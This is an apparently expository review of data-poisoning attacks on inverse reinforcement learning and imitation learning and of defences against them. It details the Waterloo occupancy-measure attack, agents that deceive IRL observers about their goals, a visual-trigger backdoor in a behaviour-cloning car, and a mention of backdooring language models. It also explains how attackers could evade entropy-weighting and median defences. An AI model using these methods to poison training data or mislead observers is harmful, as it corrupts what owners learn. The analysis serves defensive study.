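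*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from tasks whose rewards are already known, instead of assuming a model of behaviour. Such a learner could learn that drivers are careless around pedestrians even though they value pedestrians' safety. But it would need trustworthy demonstrations for those tasks, because an attacker who poisoned them could cause it to infer the wrong rewards from honest drivers on other tasks.

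## What have poisoning experiments found?

According to the mixture theorem, a learner that matches average features loses reward in proportion to the poisoned share of its data. Alipanah measured the damage to MaxEnt IRL in two small grid worlds. This appears to be the most detailed published experiment on poisoning an IRL learner. Alipanah and Pant had already presented the attack at a conference in *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (2025), and the code is in CL2-UWaterloo's public repository, *Adversarial Attacks on Maximum Entropy IRL*.

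### How the Waterloo attack works

The attacker knows the environment's transition probabilities, the true reward weights w and the expert's behaviour. It looks for the policy with the lowest true reward that the similarity bound r allows.

Alipanah makes this search manageable by looking for an occupancy measure instead of a policy. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the attacker is in state s and takes action a at step t. The attacker's problem is then

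minimise Σ xₜ(s, a) · w·φ(s)

subject to ‖ Σ xₜ(s, a) φ(s) − μ̂(expert) ‖ ≤ r

with both sums over all steps, states and actions. Further constraints make sure that some policy can produce x. The probabilities can't be negative, they must agree with the starting distribution, and the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of having just arrived there. The objective is linear and the constraints are convex, so a standard solver finds the worst policy the bound allows. Dividing xₜ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action at that step. The attacker then runs this policy to produce its demonstrations.

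The thesis calls this a "white-box" attack, but Alipanah and Pant call it "black-box" on their web page about the conference paper. The attacker needs the true reward, which few real attackers would know exactly, but not the learner's weights or step size.

For comparison, Alipanah generates demonstrations from a policy that acts at random within the same similarity bound. This shows how much of the harm comes from aiming at low reward and how much comes from differing from the expert.

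The expert, the attacker and the random policy each supply 1,000 trajectories. Every training dataset contains 1,000 trajectories, so a 10% poisoned dataset has 900 from the expert and 100 malicious ones. Alipanah uses a standard implementation of MaxEnt IRL to infer a reward from the mixture, then trains a new policy from scratch on this reward and measures how much true reward the policy earns.

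In CliffWorld, the agent has 10 steps to walk around a cliff to a goal. The goal is worth +10, a cliff cell −10, and each step costs 1. Four Rooms is a larger maze with 50 steps, where the goal is worth +1, a hazardous cell −3, and each step also costs 1. The results are averages over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms. All episodes have a fixed length, so an agent that falls off the cliff can stay there and incur the penalty repeatedly.

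### Is the damage disproportionate?

Alipanah reports that in CliffWorld, 10% malicious data hurt the final policy about as much as 50% random data, and calls the damage from such a small fraction "disproportionately severe". The returns below are approximate because they are read from plots. With only expert data, the return is about 16 in CliffWorld and about 0 in Four Rooms. With only malicious data and the loosest bounds plotted (10 in CliffWorld and 30 in Four Rooms), it falls to about −80 in both.

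The mixture theorem predicts the return for every share in between. For a 10% share in CliffWorld, the return should be 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−80) = 6.4. The table compares these predictions with the lowest value marked on the axis of each share's plot, which should be close to the lowest point of the malicious curve.

| Poisoned share | CliffWorld, predicted | CliffWorld, plot | Four Rooms, predicted | Four Rooms, plot |
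|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 6 | −8 | −8 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 2 | −12 | −12 |
| 25% | −8 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| 30% | −12.8 | −15 | −24 | −25 |
| 40% | −22.4 | −20 | −32 | −30 |
| 50% | −32 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The fit is close, although the readings are only accurate to about one axis division and bands showing the variation between seeds may stretch some of the axes. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a conference poster on the CliffWorld experiments, likewise reports a drop of about 10 units at a 10% share and a "near-linear" decline as the share grows.

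The damage is therefore proportional to the share of the data that is poisoned. Poisoning a tenth of the data does 9.6 points of damage, a tenth of the maximum of 96. That loss looks disproportionate because it is 60% of the expert's return of 16, but the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 points to every run's return would change neither the behaviour nor the loss, but would lower the percentage to 37%.

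A malicious trajectory did several times as much harm as a random one, though the reported ratio varies. Alipanah and Pant's conference paper reports that 10% malicious data had up to three times the effect of 10% random data. The thesis's comparison of 10% malicious data with 50% random data would imply a ratio of five if random data did harm in proportion to its share. The two figures may come from different similarity bounds.

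The ratio depends on the bound because the random policy stops getting worse once it can act completely at random, while the attacker keeps moving further from the expert as the bound loosens. At loose bounds, the malicious demonstrations are therefore both better aimed and further from the expert's than the random ones, so only the comparisons at tight bounds isolate the effect of aiming.

The close fit to the theorem is a little surprising, because the theorem applies to the soft policy, whereas Alipanah trains a separate policy on the inferred reward. A greedy policy's return would stay at its full level until poisoning reversed an important choice, then drop suddenly. Perhaps the choices reversed at different poisoning shares on different seeds, so that averaging smoothed out the drops, or perhaps the newly trained policy kept some of the soft policy's randomness. The averaged curves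 would look much the same in either case.

### How well hidden is the attack?

Attacks do the most damage when the similarity bound is so loose that it hardly restricts the attacker. The table shows approximate returns when all the data are malicious, again using the lowest marked values on the plots' axes. It also shows how far each return falls below the expert's, divided by the bound.

| Similarity bound r | CliffWorld return | Loss per unit of r | Four Rooms return | Loss per unit of r |
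|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | not plotted | |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 | not plotted | |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | −25 | 16 | −8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | −60 | 15 | −14 | 2.8 |
| 10 | −80 | 10 | −25 | 2.5 |
| 15 | not plotted | | −40 | 2.7 |
| 30 | not plotted | | −80 | 2.7 |

In CliffWorld, the loss grows steadily with the bound up to about 5 and then levels off, probably because the attacker cannot differ any further. CL2-UWaterloo describes the features as state-visit frequencies, which suggests that each feature counts the visits to one cell. Over 10 steps, two policies could then be at most √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 apart, and only if each stayed in a different cell for the entire run.

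A realistic expert can't be that far from any other demonstrator, because it visits several cells on its way to the goal. Suppose it passes through eight cells, including the start, and spends its last two steps at the goal. An attacker who goes straight from the start into a cliff cell and spends nine steps there differs from the expert by one visit in each of seven cells, two visits at the goal and nine in the cliff cell. The distance is √(7 + 4 + 81) ≈ 9.6, so a bound of 10 would allow even this attack.

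The returns also suggest that anyone who watched a malicious recording and knew that the cliff was dangerous would notice something wrong. To score −80 in 10 steps, a policy must spend seven or eight of them in the cliff. When all its data are malicious, the learner copies the attacker's average behaviour, so the malicious recordings must show about as much time in the cliff.

A better hidden attack does much less harm. By the same proportionality, a 10% share does damage of about 1.6 at a bound of 1 and about 0.8 at a bound of 0.5, compared with 9.6 at a bound of 10. Alipanah and Pant also note that the damage is limited when the adversary closely mimics the expert's features, even at high shares.

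Similar averages don't guarantee innocent-looking recordings, either. If we ignore limits on how the agent can move, an attacker could stay within a bound of 1 by replacing 0.9 visits to the goal per run with 0.9 visits to the cliff, spread over its five cells. Nearly every recording could then contain a fall. A person would easily recognise the falls, but a learner that hasn't yet learned that the cliff is bad has only the recordings as evidence.

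The size of the damage also depends on the fixed episode length. Alipanah chose a fixed length because an episode that ends early can reveal information about the reward, which would make the learner's performance hard to interpret. But a fixed length also lets one mistake incur the penalty many times. If falling ended the run, the worst return in CliffWorld would be about −20, from nine wasted steps and then a fall. A 10% share could then lower the return by at most about 3.6.

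The loss was smaller in Four Rooms than in CliffWorld at the same bound and share, and Alipanah offers three explanations: a larger state space, more time to recover from mistakes, and milder penalties. The milder penalties alone could explain most of the difference. The best and worst cells differ by 20 points in CliffWorld and 4 in Four Rooms, and the loss per unit of r is also roughly five times as large in CliffWorld, at least until the bound stops restricting the attacker. The result is therefore weak evidence that a larger environment offers protection.

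### Finding the malicious trajectories

Alipanah also tried to detect the malicious trajectories with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to compress each trajectory's sequence of states and actions into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then reconstruct the sequence from it. The embedding has 64 numbers for Four Rooms and 128 for CliffWorld. The training data doesn't label which trajectories are malicious, so if the malicious trajectories' embeddings form a separate group, those trajectories must differ from the expert's in behaviour.

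Alipanah looked for groups by projecting the embeddings onto two dimensions with principal component analysis and with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. In Four Rooms, the expert's trajectories formed their own clear cluster, and trajectories from attackers with looser bounds lay further from it. In CliffWorld, the groups overlapped, and the expert's trajectories split into several small clusters.

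Alipanah attributes the difference to the environments, but the attackers also had different bounds. In the detection study, the tightest bound in Four Rooms was 5, while the bounds in CliffWorld included 0.1 and 0.5. If the features are visit counts, 5 is about 7% of the largest possible distance in Four Rooms, and 0.1 is less than 1% of the largest in CliffWorld. The CliffWorld detector therefore had to detect some attackers that behaved almost exactly like the expert.

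The results for the loosest bounds are also puzzling. Visit counts over 50 steps can differ by at most about 71, so the Four Rooms attackers with bounds of 80, 150 and 300 would all be unrestricted and should solve the same problem. Yet the t-SNE plot shows distinct clusters for different levels of attack. Either the solver chose different but equally harmful policies, or the features measure more than visits.

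The study is preliminary, as Alipanah says. It evaluates the embeddings by eye and doesn't turn them into a detector with measured rates of missed attacks and false alarms. Its plots also mark the expert and the attackers in colour, which makes them easier to read than an owner's would be. An owner who found two clusters would still have to decide which to trust, and an honest expert with two good routes could also produce two clusters.

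### Demonstrators who hide their goals

Some researchers have tested how a demonstrator could fool IRL for its own benefit. A ranger, for example, might want to hide where rare animals live from a poacher who applies IRL to patrol routes. The deceiver supplies all the demonstrations in these experiments, so the results show how far a learner can be misled when it has no honest data.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves that one well-known way of hiding a reward function by acting more randomly fails against MCE-IRL. The method maximises the policy's entropy while guaranteeing a minimum expected reward. Its solution is the soft policy for a rescaled copy of the true reward, which is the kind of behaviour MCE-IRL assumes. An observer who knows the occupancy measure exactly therefore recovers a reward that ranks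 all policies in the correct order, however much reward the agent gave up.

In tests, 10 demonstrations were enough for an observer using a variant of MCE-IRL to recover a reward whose optimal policy earned almost as much as the true optimum, even when the randomising agent itself had earned little.

Chirra and colleagues' own method misleads the observer instead. The agent maximises an "anti-reward", which is high for states and actions that a good policy would avoid, while still earning a required minimum of true reward. This is nearly the reverse of the Waterloo attack, where the attacker minimises the true reward while keeping its features close to the expert's, as required. The table shows the correlation between the recovered and true rewards when an MCE-IRL observer knows the exact occupancy measure. Lower correlations mean better concealment.

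| Task | Noise in the agent's value estimates | Anti-reward based on trajectories | Anti-reward based on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The method works well only with a suitable anti-reward, and noise in the agent's value estimates hides the reward nearly as well as the better version. This is consistent with the result about randomness, because changes in which actions the agent prefers mislead MCE-IRL. Noisy value estimates can make the agent prefer a bad action to a good one, whereas a soft policy always takes better actions more often. The main practical drawback of the noise is that the amount of reward the agent loses varies widely and is hard to control.

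Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who knew about the deception. These observers grouped the agent's visits into clusters and fitted a reward to one cluster, chosen either at random or by how often the agent visited it. Both methods did worse than ordinary IRL because neither could reliably tell which visits were genuine.

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of deception to three IRL methods: MaxEnt IRL, a version of it that uses a neural network for the reward, and apprenticeship learning. Apprenticeship learning has no entropy term. It repeatedly sets the reward weights to the remaining gap between the expert's average features and its own, finds the best policy for those weights, and uses that policy to narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues point out that all three methods depend on the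 expert's average features, and their agents mislead the observer by changing those averages.

One study defines three ways an agent can deceive an observer about its goal. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any false goal, targeted deception leads it to a chosen false goal, and equivocal deception makes the true goal and a false one look equally plausible. In simulations of network defence, all three misled the observer while the agent kept at least 98% of the best possible reward.

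This may seem to conflict with Chirra and colleagues' finding that observers recover better rewards as the agent keeps more of its own reward, because the two papers measure success differently. Kim and colleagues test whether the observer correctly identifies the goal states, which are those with the highest reward. If two states have almost equal rewards, a small error can change the answer. Chirra and colleagues compare the entire reward function and the return of the policy that maximises it. It usually takes a larger change in behaviour to spoil these measures.

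Kim and colleagues' result matters for poisoning because it shows that a demonstration can perform well without being honest. An owner who accepted only demonstrations with at least 98% of the best return would accept the ones in their study. But to have the same effect on a batch learner, an attacker who supplied 10% of the data would need demonstrations whose average features were ten times as far from the honest ones, and such behaviour would probably lose much more than 2% of the reward.

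People may also distort their demonstrations without intending sabotage. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues consider a robot that serves several people with different preferences. The robot applies MaxEnt IRL to their demonstrations and then carries out the policy that maximises the inferred reward. Because this policy is a compromise, each person has an incentive to exaggerate their preferences.

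The paper's experiment uses three features and runs of 40 steps. A solver chooses one person's demonstration by weighing both the reward that person gets while demonstrating and how well the robot will later serve them. Predicting the inferred reward directly is difficult, so the solver works on the average feature counts, as the Waterloo attack does. A dataset can therefore be biased in a consistent direction even if every contributor wants the robot to be useful.

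### Learners that don't use maximum entropy

Apprenticeship learning shares the weakness because it relies on average features, but learners that don't use features can also be vulnerable. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which is related to AIRL, trains its policy to match the occupancy measure of the demonstrations directly. If it succeeds on poisoned data, the policy reproduces the mixture of honest and malicious behaviour in every state and action, and its expected reward falls in proportion to the poisoned share, as with MCE-IRL. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (Alipanah, 2025) describes an attack that is intended to make AIRL agents behave unsafely and doesn't require access to their internal parameters.

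Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions without inferring a reward, is simpler still. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a policy trained this way. The policy controlled a simulated racing car, using images of the track to select one of five actions, including accelerating. A reinforcement-learning agent provided the demonstrations.

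The attacker added a small visual mark to some images in which the demonstrator accelerated, but did not change the recorded actions. A reviewer who checked each action against its image would therefore find no mistakes. The attacker wanted the policy to accelerate whenever the mark appeared, even when it should brake or turn.

Marking 5% of the acceleration images, about 2.3% of the dataset, was enough to make the trained policy accelerate more often in marked images. In one comparison over 10 seeds, the poisoned policy chose to accelerate in 96% of marked images, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. With a less conspicuous mark, the poisoned policy accelerated in 80%. In ordinary driving, the policy poisoned with the conspicuous mark scored 839 on average and the clean policy scored 841, a difference too small for an owner to notice.

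The driving score stayed close to normal until the attacker had marked 70–80% of the acceleration images, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data made training unstable. A simpler explanation is that a policy trained only on marked examples of acceleration doesn't learn to accelerate without the mark. Either way, heavier poisoning would make the attack easier for the owner to notice, because the car couldn't drive normally.

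The harm also depended on timing. Kalra and colleagues showed the conspicuous mark up to 100 times during a drive. At random moments, it lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating is often harmless. At moments when the policy was confident that a different action was right, it lowered the score to about −4,700, though the standard error was large, at about 1,200. For the less conspicuous mark, the score was 842 with random timing and 577 with this targeted timing. An evaluation that showed the mark only at random moments would have greatly underestimated the danger.

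This attack wouldn't work in the same way on a linear IRL learner whose features measure only things like grass, cars and pedestrians. The learner has no feature for a mark on the image, so it can't connect the mark to any action unless the mark interferes with measuring the other features. MCE-IRL's small set of features leaves it vulnerable to shifts in the average, but also prevents it from learning some hidden triggers. A learner that builds its reward from raw images wouldn't have that protection.

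The 2.3% is also hard to compare with the 10% in the Waterloo experiments. In the Waterloo experiments, honest demonstrations covered the same choices as the attacker's, which diluted the attacker's effect. With the 2.3%, no honest image contained the mark, so the attacker supplied all the evidence about what to do when it appeared, despite altering only a small part of the dataset.

An October 2025 study found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in both small and large language models. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data when the trigger never appears in honest data, but this doesn't imply that 250 bad trajectories would ruin any IRL learner.

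The Waterloo experiments and those of Kalra and colleagues don't settle this question for demonstrations, because they varied the poisoned share without testing different dataset sizes at a fixed number of poisoned examples. A direct test would keep the 100 malicious CliffWorld trajectories and raise the number of expert ones from 900 to 9,900. If the loss depends on the share, as the mixture theorem implies, it should fall from about 10 points to about 1. But if the malicious trajectories covered a situation that no expert trajectory included, the extra 9,000 expert trajectories would do little to correct the learner's behavior there.

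## Which existing methods tolerate corrupted demonstrations?

The learners in these poisoning experiments weighted every demonstration equally. Several other methods try to limit the influence of bad demonstrations. Some look for disagreement within the dataset, and others use outside information, such as a few trusted demonstrations. Most of these methods clone behaviour without inferring a reward, and many were designed to handle careless demonstrators rather than saboteurs.

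### Weighting demonstrations by entropy

Good demonstrators usually agree on most choices, so demonstrations that contradict them make the combined data look more random. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, use this to find bad demonstrations. Their method gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the owner believes to be trustworthy. For any set of weights, the method finds the policy with the highest entropy that matches the weighted average features, much as MCE-IRL does. It then picks the weights w that make this highest entropy as low as possible:

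min over w, max over π: H(π), subject to μ(π) = weighted average of the demonstrated features

A demonstration that contradicts the others raises the entropy, so its weight should fall to zero.

Unlike MCE-IRL, this method evaluates the policy only in the recorded states, so it needs neither a simulator nor transition probabilities. It also does not learn a reward, although its designers expect the same weights to work in MaxEnt IRL.

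The two-action example shows when the weighting helps. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, and the owner sets M to the true number of honest ones. Honest demonstrators choose the safe action 60% of the time, and the attacker always shows the risky one.

| Poisoned share | Chance of risky action, no defence | Chance of risky action, entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 40% |
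| 20% | 52% | 65% |
| 30% | 58% | 83% |

When 10% of the demonstrations are poisoned, the method undoes the attack completely. When 20% are poisoned, most of the demonstrations are risky, so the quickest way to lower the entropy is to discard honest safe ones, which makes the attack worse. The defence changes from helping to harming at 16.7%, the same share at which an undefended greedy policy reverses its choice. In this example, the defence therefore doesn't help an owner who deploys the greedy policy.

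Longer tasks give the method more evidence for identifying corrupted demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration also contains a second choice, on which 99% of honest demonstrators agree. If an attacker who supplies 20% of the demonstrations gets both choices wrong, removing the attacker's demonstrations lowers the total entropy to 0.73, while removing the same number of honest ones leaves it at about 1.2, so the method correctly removes the attacker's. But if the attacker makes the usual choice where honest demonstrators almost all agree and the risky choice only where they are divided, removing honest demonstrations lowers the entropy to 0.70, slightly below 0.73, so the method keeps the attacker's. An attacker who knows how the defence works would use this second strategy.

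Hussein and colleagues first tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid. It gave two correct demonstrations a weight of 0.5 each and gave no weight to adversarial or random ones. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 83% when the dataset included adversarial demonstrations and to 92% when it included random ones. A demonstration with zero weight can't affect the policy, so perhaps the accuracy figure includes states that only the rejected demonstrations visited. The method could also reject random demonstrations when they outnumbered correct ones, since random actions always raise the entropy.

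A later version, R-MaxEnt, appears in Hussein, Crowe and colleagues' *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*. They tested it on two standard control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, with six demonstrations in each. They made adversarial demonstrations by replacing the expert's actions with opposite ones. When two of the six demonstrations were adversarial, R-MaxEnt gave those two zero weight and the other four full weight, while the performance of ordinary behavioural cloning, GAIL and two other imitation methods fell. With only good data, R-MaxEnt did worse than GAIL and those two methods, which could each draw 1.5 million extra samples from a simulator.

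Hussein and colleagues also taught a Yumi robot to make tea. Three participants gave 12 demonstrations each, adding the ingredients in any order. A neural network recognised seven basic actions, such as adding milk or stirring, and the features recorded which actions came before others. An adversarial demonstration left out an ingredient. With no adversarial demonstrations, R-MaxEnt and ordinary cloning both predicted the correct action 100% of the time. As the researchers added more, cloning got worse, while R-MaxEnt held steady until the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones.

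Reversing every action and forgetting the milk are both obvious errors, so these tests are fairly easy for a method that looks for inconsistency. The method can't tell an attack from an unusual preference. The participants had instructions to use every ingredient, but in an ordinary household, the method would treat someone who takes tea without milk as an adversary. The owner also has to know M. In the 60–40 example without an attacker, setting M to 90 instead of 100 makes the method discard ten honest risky demonstrations, which lowers the learned chance of a risky action from 40% to 33%.

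### Modelling unreliable actions

An older approach evaluates individual actions instead of whole demonstrations and, unlike R-MaxEnt, infers a reward. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) assume that most recorded actions are sound and a few are badly wrong. Each action has a hidden reliability with a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak and fairly heavy tails suit data with a few large exceptions.

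The learner is given neither the reward nor the reliability of each action, so it estimates both with an expectation–maximisation algorithm. It estimates how reliable each action is under the current reward, updates the reward with less influence from the unreliable actions, and repeats both steps. Zheng and colleagues report that this method learns significantly more accurately than earlier methods on synthetic data and real vehicle routes with noticeable noise.

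This works for scattered errors because no sensible reward explains them. A trip with one wrong turn on a familiar route stands out from the others. But if an attacker submits many trips with the same wrong turn, a reward that favours the turn can explain them all, and the honest trips may start to look like noise. Hussein and colleagues (2021), who were proposing a rival method, say the Bayesian approach tolerates up to about 10% random noise and can't handle structured adversarial behaviour.

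Repeated reweighting can increase the influence of corrupted demonstrations. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares its method with Noisy BC, a form of behavioural cloning that fits a policy, weights each recorded action by its probability under that policy, and fits again. If bad actions have a large weight in one round, they gain more in the next, while unusual but informative actions from uncorrupted demonstrations lose influence.

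In the two-action example, if 60% of the demonstrations are safe, the policy chooses the safe action 60%, 69% and 77% of the time in successive rounds, approaching 100%. An attacker who supplies 20% of the demonstrations raises the risky share to 52%. The same feedback then raises the chance of a risky action to 54% and 56%, and after enough rounds the policy almost always takes it. Like entropy weighting, this method amplifies whichever action is in the majority.

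### Training on the median batch

Liu and colleagues' own method, Robust Behavior Cloning, allows an attacker to alter any state-action pairs in any way, up to a fixed share δ of the data. Ordinary cloning minimises the average loss, −log π(a|s), over all recorded pairs, and a few extreme pairs can distort an average. Liu and colleagues split the pairs at random into small batches, compute the average loss ℓⱼ in each batch j, and compare policies by the median batch:

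min over π, max over π′: medianⱼ ( ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) )

Here π′ is a second policy, trained to fit the data better than π. If π is close to the expert's policy, no choice of π′ can fit the median batch much better than π does. In practice, the program reshuffles the batches at each step, finds the one with the median difference in fit between the two policies, and uses it to improve both.

Each batch must contain at most 1/(3δ) pairs, where δ is the fraction of pairs the attacker alters. In a dataset of N pairs, the attacker alters δN pairs and so spoils at most δN batches. With b pairs per batch, there are N/b batches, so the spoiled fraction is at most bδ, which is at most one third. At least two thirds of the batches are therefore clean, which keeps the median within the range of clean values.

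At a corrupted share of 10%, this rule allows three pairs per batch. At 20% it allows only one, so the method takes a plain median over individual losses. Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any share below one half, but above one third the rule doesn't allow even one pair per batch.

The theorem bounds the learner's shortfall in reward by a quantity of the order

√( log|Π| / N + τ ) / (1 − γ)²

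where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and τ is the final value of the objective above. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second contains a part proportional to δ, which remains however much data the owner collects, and another part that reflects how badly the program solved a non-convex problem.

The theorem covers arbitrary alterations, including those of an attacker who knows the defence, but its guarantee on reward is weak. If the unstated constants equal 1, then with 10% corruption and a discount factor of 0.9 it limits the loss to about 32, although rewards of at most 1 per step can't total more than 10. In the same setting, the mixture theorem limits the loss of an undefended MCE-IRL learner to 1. However, that learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, whereas a behavioural cloning learner doesn't and can drift into unfamiliar states after a small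 mistake.

The experimental results are much more encouraging than the bound. Liu and colleagues used four simulated walking and running robots and 60,000 state-action pairs. They corrupted up to 20% of the actions by replacing them with random values between −1 and 1, or with either −1 or 1 chosen at random. Over 20 trials, Robust Behavior Cloning performed nearly as well as the expert, while ordinary cloning failed badly. With 15% of the actions corrupted, more data brought the robust method closer to the expert, but ordinary cloning still performed badly. The two methods took about the same time to train.

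These corruptions are random, so they partly cancel each other. An attacker who knew the defence could shift every altered action slightly in the same direction. The corrupted batches would then have ordinary losses, and one of them would sometimes be the median batch.

A median can also discard rare honest information. Suppose 1% of the recorded pairs involve a pedestrian and each batch has three pairs, so at most 3% of the batches contain a pedestrian. Two policies that differ only in how they treat pedestrians have the same loss on all the other batches, so the median difference between them is zero and a direct comparison does not favor the safer one. The theorem allows this because it limits the average error over all states, and a rare state contributes little to that average. A neural network may still behave sensibly around pedestrians if it has learned to avoid other obstacles, but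 the median does not guarantee this.

### Scores and rankings

An owner who knows which demonstrations are better doesn't have to infer it from the majority. Ranking methods use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which demonstration A ranks above demonstration B with probability

exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

where r(A) is A's total reward. The learner looks for a reward that makes the given ranking likely. In the two-action example, a trusted ranking that always places safe above risky gives λ a positive sign, regardless of how many risky demonstrations there are. Poisoned demonstrations can even become useful examples of what to avoid.

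When a method relies on ranked demonstrations, the attacker has to corrupt the ranking. If demonstrators rank their own work, this is no harder than submitting a bad demonstration. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a ranking can't compare demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) describes several other ways to score demonstrations. Two methods, 2IWIL and ICGAIL, start with a small set of trajectories that have confidence scores and learn to score the rest. An attacker could corrupt that set or imitate its best-scoring examples. Another method reduces the reward for unusual trajectories. A fourth checks whether a demonstration is feasible under a learned model of the environment's dynamics, but harmful demonstrations, such as a recording of a car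 hitting a pedestrian, can also be feasible.

Some methods estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the data as a number β, which controls how consistently their actions follow a shared reward. Actions are nearly random when β is close to zero and nearly always the best available when β is large. Estimating β reduces the influence of unskilled demonstrators, but a skilled adversary looks like an expert under the false reward they want to teach.

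### Rewards that satisfy every demonstrator

Kim and colleagues (2026) use outside information about quality in a different way. For each demonstrator, they assume a known upper limit on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under the true reward. A candidate reward r stays in the running only if, for every demonstrator,

best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ declared shortfall

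The constraints are linear, so a standard solver can search the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding a demonstrator can only rule out rewards. A constant reward satisfies every constraint, so the method also needs a way to choose among the remaining rewards. It picks the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline, such as acting at random.

The advantage is that frequent mistakes don't count as preferences. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so none came close to the best behaviour, but together they covered all the portals. In another, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, up to all 20. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so zero is ideal.

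| Demonstrators | Feasible reward set | MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1, who knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| 1, in the test with growing knowledge | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| 20, the last of whom knows every portal | 0.002 | 0.330 |

MaxEnt IRL hardly benefits from 20 specialists because people ignore portals in most of the data. A ranking method did worse than both, and Kim and colleagues did not report its results.

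Another experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge answers to arithmetic tasks that need up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the rest. The model preferred the best answer to a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The MaxEnt baseline averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The theory requires demonstrators to declare their shortfall truthfully, as all of these did. In the two-action example, let the two rewards be non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose a thousand honest demonstrators always choose the safe action and declare a shortfall of up to 0.1. They rule out every reward that places the risky action more than 0.1 above the safe one. One attacker always chooses the risky action and declares a shortfall of zero, which rules out every reward that places the safe action above the risky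 one. All the remaining rewards rate the risky action at least as highly as the safe one, so the selection step can at best choose a reward that rates them equally.

If a learner treats each demonstration as a strict constraint, one false demonstration can make it discard a preference that a thousand people share. The same demonstration would barely change what the average-based batch learner infers. But an attacker gains nothing by flooding the strict learner with copies, since a hundred copies of a demonstration impose the same constraint as one.

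The danger largely disappears if the owner sets the shortfalls and gives strangers a large one. With a declared shortfall of 1, the stranger's constraint in this example rules out nothing. The version for neural networks is also less fragile because it replaces the strict constraints with a penalty averaged over all demonstrators, so one liar among a thousand has little influence unless the penalty is very large. If the owner doesn't know the shortfalls, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and reducing them while monitoring performance on validation data, but the owner would need validation data they trust.

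### Keeping the good parts of bad demonstrations

The methods so far accept, reject or reweight demonstrations or isolated actions. Dasgupta's Divide and Repair assumes that an attacker may alter only part of a trajectory and tries to keep the rest usable. It requires a small set of trajectories that are guaranteed to be clean. The method cuts every trajectory into two or three equal parts and compares each part with the matching clean parts, using the occupancy measure and the Fréchet distance. The occupancy measure shows how much their states and actions overlap. The Fréchet distance is the greatest gap between two points that move forward along the two paths, at whatever speeds keep that gap smallest.

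A classifier uses both numbers to accept or reject the part. The method still accepts a rejected part if it earns nearly as much reward as the clean ones, because it may show a new way to do the task. The learner then trains a separate policy, called an option, on the accepted data for each stage of the task and runs the options one after another.

Dasgupta tested the method on LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Attacks altered 30%, 60% or 90% of 1,000 trajectories, and between 30% and 90% of the actions in each altered trajectory. One kind of attack changed consecutive actions, and another used the gradient of the reward to choose which actions to swap. The classifier correctly classified 75% of whole trajectories and about 70% of partial ones. It accepted fewer than 10% of the adversarial examples.

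The repaired policies did well. When 60% of the trajectories had 60% of their actions altered, beginning near the end, repair raised the score from −17 to 270. In the worst listed case, it raised the score from −549 to 269.

But most of this success probably came from the trusted data. In 12 of the 18 two-part tests with 60% or 90% of the trajectories altered, the method rejected both parts, and the score after repair was always 268.76, presumably the score from the clean trajectories alone. In the other six, it kept one part, and the average score was almost the same, at 270.4. Keeping good parts helped somewhat more in the three-part tests. The average score was 273 in the two tests where the method kept something, compared with 256 when it rejected everything.

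With 30% of the trajectories altered, the undefended policies still scored between about 265 and 280, so there was no damage to repair. This fits the earlier result that greedy policies often keep the right choice as long as most demonstrations still show it.

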